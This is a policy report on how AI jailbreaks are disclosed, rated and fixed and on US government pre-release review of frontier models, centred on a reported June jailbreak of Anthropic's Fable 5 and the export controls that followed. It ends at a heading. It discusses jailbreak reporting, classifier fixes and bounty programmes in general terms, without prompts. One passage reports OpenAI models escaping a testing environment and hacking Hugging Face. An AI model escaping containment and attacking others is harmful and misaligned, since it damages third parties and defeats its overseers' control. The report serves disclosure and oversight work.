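Finders and companies usually set disclosure deadlines themselves. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch comes out, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

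A flaw that affects many companies' products needs a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has filled this role since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. CERT/CC receives reports, works on fixes with all the affected companies and helps decide when to publish, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

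### Why jailbreaks are harder to fix

A programmer can usually fix a software vulnerability by finding and changing the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak has no such lines to change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in a machine-learning model are harder to identify precisely than a programmer's mistakes because data shape the model, though they can be easy to exploit. The developer has to train the model or its classifiers on examples of the attack and hope that they learn to recognise similar attacks.

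A software patch normally either closes a flaw or fails to, but a retrained classifier blocks some percentage of attempts, so it is unclear when a developer has finished fixing a jailbreak. A publication deadline therefore needs a definition of "fixed", such as a minimum blocking rate for the reported technique and for a set of variations on it.

A fixed jailbreak can also start working again. Developers retrain classifiers for other reasons, often to block fewer harmless requests, and each change may undo an earlier fix. Software companies face a similar problem, so they rerun old tests on every new version. An AI developer can do the same by keeping each reported jailbreak and testing it, with variations, on every new model and classifier.

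Finally, a jailbreak may work on several developers' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. If one company quietly fixes its own model, attackers can use the same technique on another.

A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, so developers have less reason to delay publication once the fix works, unless other developers' models are still vulnerable.

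### Legal protection for people who look for jailbreaks

To find a jailbreak, a researcher usually has to ask for output that the developer's terms of use forbid. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue. Some evidence, such as real or synthetic child sexual abuse material, is also illegal to possess, so even a careful researcher could commit a crime by documenting a jailbreak.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that developers can't find all the important flaws in their own systems. They proposed standard report forms and rules for testers, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such infrastructure could work. Companies and agencies would subscribe to tags, so Meta, for example, would automatically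 receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

The legal protection is called a safe harbour. HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard version in January. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim against them.

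The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, so a researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on five companies' models needs permission from all five. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, although a researcher with permission is less likely to break computer-crime law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends legal safe harbours for researchers who follow published rules, disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. If a dispute arose, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers can already put testing permissions and a promise not to retaliate into their own terms, without waiting for legislation.

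Developers also pay for reports of some jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. By March 2026, the top reward in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which concentrates on biology, was $35,000. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. These programmes reward people for finding the worst failures, but people who find a narrow jailbreak by accident also need somewhere to report it.

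### Where to send a report

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI failures. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models professionally, so it has an interest in more outside testing, but the developers' published terms mostly support the finding.

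| Developer and type of harm | How to report a jailbreak | Reward | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Private programme, by application | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Programme open to anyone | None | Allowed once the finder has coordinated timing with Anthropic |
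| OpenAI, biology | Private programme | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | None | No jailbreak programme |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | None | No jailbreak programme |

OpenAI also has a general programme for safety flaws, the *Safety Bug Bounty*. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine, which sensibly keeps out trivial reports. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement suits ordinary software better, because a serious jailbreak may have no discrete remedy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, one OpenAI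 team sorts both safety and security reports, so researchers don't have to know which kind they have found.

Google's bounty programme covers some attacks on AI products but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Google argues that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right that fixes take long-term work, it still needs to hear about the problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, which gave no acknowledgement and no way to explain a jailbreak method.

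An address for reports isn't enough if nobody answers them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could later help victims prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this fear caused SpaceXAI's silence, and a shortage of staff to handle reports would explain it just as well.

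Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI support both paid and unpaid programmes for reporting jailbreaks. But according to Professional Security, they advise developers to set up the underlying processes first, because developers without them might mishandle reports.

### Confirming and rating a jailbreak

The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the mode, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. A jailbreak that works under one set of these conditions may fail under another.

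The developer should then test variations of the jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce jailbreaks, test them across the industry, rate them and share the results within the government.

The June dispute shows why developers should test reported jailbreaks quickly. On 12 June, Anthropic's executives told officials that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, but the company didn't publish its comparison until 30 June. If Anthropic had completed those tests as soon as Amazon reported the jailbreak, it could have given officials results to check. The results might not have changed the officials' decision, but they would have been stronger evidence than an executive's assurance.

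Developers mostly rate the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Gleave says that companies dispute even FAR.AI's ratings, although it has good contacts there, and set their own timetables for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper want published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders could still overrule the expert, but the company would have to publish how often they did. The draft severity scale that Anthropic and its partners published in July would supply common criteria for cybersecurity.

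In June, Anthropic brought in an outside expert, Moussouris. Axios reported that the administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", though she had helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and had sat on several government advisory boards. That doesn't answer her technical arguments, but officials can easily dismiss a reviewer the developer chose during a dispute. They would find it harder to dismiss one both sides had agreed on beforehand.

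CAISI could take this role, but CNAS's proposal would also let CAISI and the NSA authorise publication. The same government that can block a model would then help decide how serious a jailbreak is and when researchers may discuss it. It would be better for an independent coordinator such as CERT/CC to decide on publication, using evidence from the government's testers.

### Temporary measures

A lasting fix can take weeks, so the developer may need to limit the danger sooner. CNAS lists responses that range from patching a single jailbreak to cutting off public access. In between, the developer can change the safeguards more broadly or limit access to people with a verified identity. The developer should choose a response based on the severity of the jailbreak.

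Fable 5 could already pass blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a middle course, Anthropic could presumably have sent a much wider range of coding and security requests there while it worked on a better classifier. Many programmers would have lost much of Fable 5's benefit for a few weeks, but everyone else could have kept using it. It isn't publicly known whether either side considered this, or whether the government would have accepted it.

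A temporary measure is more realistic if the developer has prepared for it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that companies write response plans, test how staff escalate urgent problems and build relationships with outside specialists before they need them. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Responding faster might give the company more time to act before officials become involved.

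Anthropic retains requests for 30 days, so it can search them to check whether anyone else has used a newly reported technique. This is among the most important facts in deciding how urgent the report is. The retention began when the models launched, not as part of the June repair. Anthropic says it also uses the data to catch new jailbreaks and reduce mistaken blocks.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) explains that the retention policy overrides contracts where Anthropic had agreed to keep no data, and that customers can't opt out. Anthropic says it records every time an employee views the data, does not train new models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

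### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

Anthropic says its new classifier, which it trained while working with the government, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. In the other cases, the model may give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A classifier that blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts may still let one through if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a prompt that fails once may fail every time. Anthropic's monitoring can also detect a long run of blocked requests. But developers still need other safeguards behind the classifier, because repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

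The figure also covers only the reported technique, not new techniques with the same purpose. An attacker who reads that one method no longer works will look for another. A fuller report on the repair would include a second figure for variations the developer did not use in training.

The main drawback is that the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement. Even a small rise could affect many people, because programmers send far more ordinary requests than attackers send jailbreaks.

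In a June post for Luta Security, Moussouris had warned of this drawback, but she had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic did block the technique, though with the drawback she predicted. She later added that overactive safeguards waste computing power and leave bugs in place for attackers to find.

Some of the blocking may be temporary. Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier, and Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests than its predecessor. Loosening a classifier might make an old jailbreak work again, so the tests for every later version should include the Amazon technique.

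CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware). This is good practice, since a company shouldn't be the only one to check its own fixes. A short public statement from CAISI on what it tried and how often it succeeded would have been much more useful to others than Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

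### Telling other developers and the government

In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to privately share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says the members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards.

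Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both may be right, because the companies exchange information confidentially, so outsiders can't see how much they share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask the companies to publish how often they use the arrangement. The initial group left out SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, so it can't warn everyone who may have the same problem.

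Researchers often can't warn other developers themselves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes require confidentiality, and neither clearly lets researchers tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on that developer's model. Anthropic's open cybersecurity programme explicitly permits this, and the biology programmes should too.

FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, would make it easier to notify more parties about a flaw. The finder fills in one form, with six required fields, and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. By default the tool keeps no copy, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a large collection of unfixed flaws. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and obtained commitments from several recipients, but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

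When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and provide the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the federal vulnerability clearinghouse.
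- It will create teams for joint security research and set aside computing power for the government's work.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The second commitment is the most relevant to a jailbreak report, but it has no deadline, and Anthropic did not define "significant". If Anthropic stated a severity level and a deadline in hours, both sides would know what to expect. The other commitments require staff and computing power that a smaller developer might struggle to provide, which is a reason not to apply Anthropic's list unchanged to every developer.

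The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between voluntary information sharing, in which companies exchange early warnings, and incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, often because a law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if their warnings can lead to penalties. Anthropic's position after June combines the two, because it offered to share information voluntarily, but Lutnick's letter of 30 June also made reporting malicious activity a condition for keeping the controls off. Other developers may conclude that an early warning could be used against them.

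### Publication

Anthropic expects to publish details of a serious flaw in other people's software after about a month, but participants in its biology programme need its consent to describe a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. Its bounty programme for flaws in its own software is more open than the biology programme, and supports publication once the company and the finder have agreed on the timing.

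Developers have good reason to be more secretive about biology jailbreaks. A jailbreak prompt may still work on another company's model, and dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the method that produced them. These risks justify withholding the prompts and outputs, but not permanently banning people from saying that someone found a universal jailbreak, how long the fix took and whether anyone checked it.

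Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, roughly, that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could always tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, notify everyone affected, set the delay, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

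Strict secrecy can also backfire. Some skilled testers refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements, and others post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can use them before any developer responds. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Its open programme for Fable 5 solves the secrecy problem, but it paid nothing when it started, so it does little to discourage such sales.

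The Amazon report would have suited a short public advisory. Amazon and Anthropic could have published an agreed description of what the technique did, which models it affected and when Anthropic had fixed it, without including the prompts. Instead, the public had to piece this together from Moussouris's post, Anthropic's announcement and the accounts of unnamed officials.

### Whom should the finder tell first?

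Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplied Anthropic with computing power, resold its models and competed with it as a developer of frontier models. Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown as an investor but might gain as a competitor. There is no good public evidence that either interest influenced its decision to speak to officials.

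Amazon told Anthropic first, as Herrera and Nolan reported. But Andy Jassy spoke to the White House two days after the launch. Anthropic therefore had at most two days to respond before officials knew, whereas coordinated disclosure would normally allow weeks.

There are several arguments for telling the government this early. A developer has reasons to play down a report, especially in the week of a major launch, and the finder can't tell whether the developer will act. The government can warn banks, power companies and other likely targets, which a developer may be unable to do alone. It may also have intelligence about who is already using the technique. Jassy was also concerned about other developers' models, and a problem across the industry is more clearly the government's business than one company's bug. Nolan left open whether officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable 5.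 If they had, the company could hardly have kept the finding from them.

One argument for waiting is that only the developer can repair the model, and it usually understands the safeguards best. Officials who hear of a jailbreak before the developer has tested it have to act on an incomplete account, and in June they went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. Competitors could also use early reports to damage each other. And if developers can lose a product over a report, they will be less willing to invite outside testing.

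The best rule would depend on how dangerous the jailbreak is. For most jailbreaks, the finder should tell the developer and give it a fixed time to respond, then go to a coordinator or the government if the developer does nothing. If someone is already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, or if it gives attackers a major new ability, the finder should tell the developer and the government's technical testers at the same time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would similarly notify the affected developers and relevant agencies together.

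Under this rule, Amazon could have told CAISI about the jailbreak on 11 June if it honestly believed the danger was severe. A call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary is a much worse channel, because neither can reproduce the jailbreak and the call leaves no public record. Finders should also disclose in the report any financial interest in the developer or its rivals. Most of the damage in June, though, came from how quickly officials restricted the models after hearing about the jailbreak.

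### Does good practice protect a developer from an order?

No public official document appears to say that following these practices protects a developer from an order like the one in June. Safe harbours in this field protect researchers from developers and don't cover government action against a developer. The NCSC and AISI guidance is advice on running a reporting programme. ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 come from a standards body and don't limit the Commerce Department's powers.

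Lutnick's letter of 30 June comes closest, because it links the end of the controls to commitments by Anthropic. But he can still reimpose the controls if circumstances change, even if Anthropic meets those commitments. He also wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. That approval followed a specific fix, and Lutnick set no general standard that another developer could meet in advance.

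Good practice may still make an order less likely. The day after the June order, an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. That is one person's opinion, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, so a faster fix might not have been enough.

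## How does the US government now review models before release?

The US government reviews frontier models before release only if their developers agree. The process comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the June directive, and from a framework that officials completed in August but did not publish. CAISI also tests models under separate agreements with five developers. None of these arrangements lets anyone block a release. But the Commerce Department still has the export powers it used against Anthropic, so a company may not feel free to refuse a review.

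### The executive order of 2 June

Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May. An early draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a later draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a version without a ceremony, which allows up to 30 days.

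The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review. Section 3(a) requires them to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. The tests concern only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

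The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on known tests, and the tests might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most. The order reduces the uncertainty a little by letting developers ask about a model while they are still developing it.

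Under section 3(b), a developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

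The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before everyone else gets it, so a public launch could come well over 30 days after the developer hands over the model.

The order sets no standard that a model must meet. If the government finds a problem, the developer doesn't have to fix it and may still release the model. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

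That assurance limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have by law, so Lutnick could require an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued Lutnick for breaking the order's promise.

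Anthropic launched both models a week after Trump signed the order, before the new process existed, so any pre-launch government tests of Fable 5 took place under earlier arrangements.

### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nearly everything else known about it comes from unnamed people familiar with a White House meeting the next day, where officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Officials had circulated an earlier draft for comments. At the meeting, they did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, so the companies are relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

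The most detailed accounts are Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They add to the order's published text and differ from it in places:

| | Executive order (published) | August framework (press accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
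| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Stage of development | Developers may ask about models still under development | Models should be as close to launch as possible |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who is in charge | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
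| Security | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | No known criteria, and no word on whether foreign governments qualify |

According to these accounts, neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. One of Axios' sources said officials in effect expect companies to know when they are making a new frontier model. The NSA's classified threshold may provide a more exact test that the companies in the room did not see, in which case a company near the threshold would still have to ask whether its model is covered.

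Asking for models that are nearly ready for launch lets evaluators test the safeguards that users will encounter. But if they find a serious weakness, the developer must either delay a planned launch or release the model with a known problem.

Such a review also comes too late to prevent harm during development. In July, OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. A framework for launch-ready models would not have required a review before that test.

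The rule on employees' access is ambiguous. Axios wrote only that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would stop or limit a company's use of its unreleased model for as long as a month. That would make the review much more disruptive for a company that uses its newest model to do research. But the order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model, so the rule may instead be an ordinary security precaution aimed at government employees.

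### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they might include such models later. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported on 13 August, citing WIRED, that the White House was preparing to add open-weight models once they reached frontier-level abilities.

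There is a strong argument for testing open-weight models before release. Nobody can recall them afterward, so testing them beforehand is much more valuable than it is for hosted models. The lag AISI measured in cybersecurity is also only a matter of months, so abilities the government reviews this month could be available without any review next year.

A voluntary American process can do little about the open-weight models that worry US officials most, because most of them are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the process was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. Including open-weight models would therefore mainly affect American developers such as Nvidia. These developers disagree about whether being left out helps them. Exclusion spares them a review,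 but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

### Secrecy

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the order doesn't require officials to publish the framework. People defending the decision to withhold it told Mitchell that the framework raises national security concerns and is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

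Chilson's distinction is sound. Knowing how to submit a model, who will examine it and how long they will take does not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Secrecy also works against the government's aim of getting companies to take part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Agencies could publish the process now and change it later, as they regularly do with guidance.

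Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Around that time, Axios' sources said companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. A White House official replied that work with industry on "the implementation of the framework" was continuing.

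The order doesn't require officials to name the models they have reviewed or publish any results. A staged release, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, may suggest that officials had a say, but it doesn't show what they tested or found.

### CAISI's agreements and powers

CAISI was already testing models before the order. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, now SpaceXAI. These three, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, are the five developers counted by Tech Jack Solutions. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and do related research, according to a press release quoted by Fortune (2026). CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

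CAISI tests models' abilities and safeguards, but it can't order a developer to fix a model or withhold it from release. Although testing is voluntary, a bad result could have serious consequences if BIS, also part of the Commerce Department, responded by requiring a licence.

The White House gave CAISI no role in the June order. The order mentions the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, only as one of several bodies to consult, and BGR notes that the May draft did not include even this. CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House was working on the order, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said people would ask whether the government was reducing the centre's role or redefining it. A White House spokesperson answered that many agencies contribute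 to the president's AI agenda.

By November CAISI was weaker. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes an office with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

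Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. The June dispute gives the critics some support, because the public had no independent assessment of either Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon or Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor. A testing body that reports to the White House and publishes nothing could not settle a similar dispute.

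### The clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Section 2(d) of the order covers flaws that AI models find in other software. It told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to form a clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from unknowingly duplicating each other's searches, check reported flaws, and decide which most urgently need patches.

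The White House announced the program, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Participation is voluntary, and the Treasury seems to be focusing first on banks and other financial companies, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system that receives reports, according to The Record.

In August, CISA put the software into use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that it checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. It then passes those that qualify to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure. The service is much more modest than the order described, but it is useful when AI models produce more reports than people can read. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*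 (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

Another weakness was that, when Gold Eagle launched, the legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. Without those protections, a company might worry that details it shared about a flaw could be used against it in court.

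### Is there a standard for jailbreaks found after release?

The order sets no standard for how a developer or the government should respond to a jailbreak found after release. It never mentions jailbreaks, and Section 3 ends with the choice of trusted partners. The order assigns Gold Eagle to handle software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks.

Press accounts of the August framework don't mention a severity scale, a deadline for repairs or a procedure for withdrawing a model, though the framework itself may address these. Axios' sources said in September that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

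The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October, may change how the government reviews models before release. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Under its charter, the task force will review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Bessent and Hegseth among the members and Sacks among the outside participants.

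The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its conclusions are due around 12 February 2027, though it may take longer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

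In the same week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But nobody had publicly said how quickly a company must report a jailbreak or what counts as adequate correction. A developer could take three days to confirm a report, reasonably think it had acted responsibly, and then learn that officials considered this a delay. Anthropic was in much the same position in June.

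The administration's other recent agreement also leaves these questions unresolved. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to set up internal controls, create a team to check them, use an outside auditor and have an independent board committee provide oversight. The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so it is broader than the June tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees it as a move away from government scrutiny and towards what Trump called "self-policing" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

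The signatories met members of the task force on 3 December and agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those standards could include a timetable for handling jailbreaks, but each company would set its own.

### Is the review really voluntary?

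The White House says the review is voluntary. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. The task force's charter also leaves industry with the main responsibility for managing risks. Officials could add that the June directive was separate, issued under a different law in response to one danger, and that Sacks called it a reluctant last resort.

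Critics think the process puts pressure on companies in ways the order doesn't mention. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join, taking part could become the standard for judging the rest. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or trusted partner status. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing those partners to punish companies it dislikes.

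A company can weigh the loss of a contract like any other cost, but losing a product worldwide in an afternoon is much harder to accept. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's habit of intervening in individual companies without clear rules a "shadow AI policy". When the same officials ask for early access to a model, a developer has to consider what else those officials could do.

However, the June directive is weaker evidence of coercion than it first seems. People close to Anthropic say the company had let the government test Fable 5 and had told officials the launch date. If so, Lutnick was not punishing it for refusing a review, but taking part also gives a developer little protection. Other developers could decide against reviews for that reason, though most would probably rather have officials who know their model and will call them before sending a letter.

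The order describes the review as voluntary, but Anthropic has the least choice about taking part. If it refused to cooperate, Lutnick could decide that it had broken its 30 June commitments and require a licence again.

Other developers have received no such letter. How much they should worry about one depends on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, which is legally unsettled. If a court decided that it does not, the Commerce Department would lose most of its power under present law to withdraw a hosted model, and a developer could decline a review at much less risk.

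## Would the same restrictions reach other developers?

Other developers have already faced milder restrictions, which came as requests rather than orders. Less than two weeks after the June directive, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and later in the year the NSA reportedly asked at least two companies to stop a line of research. Anthropic is still the only developer publicly known to have received a binding order to cut off a model.

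### The staged release of GPT-5.6

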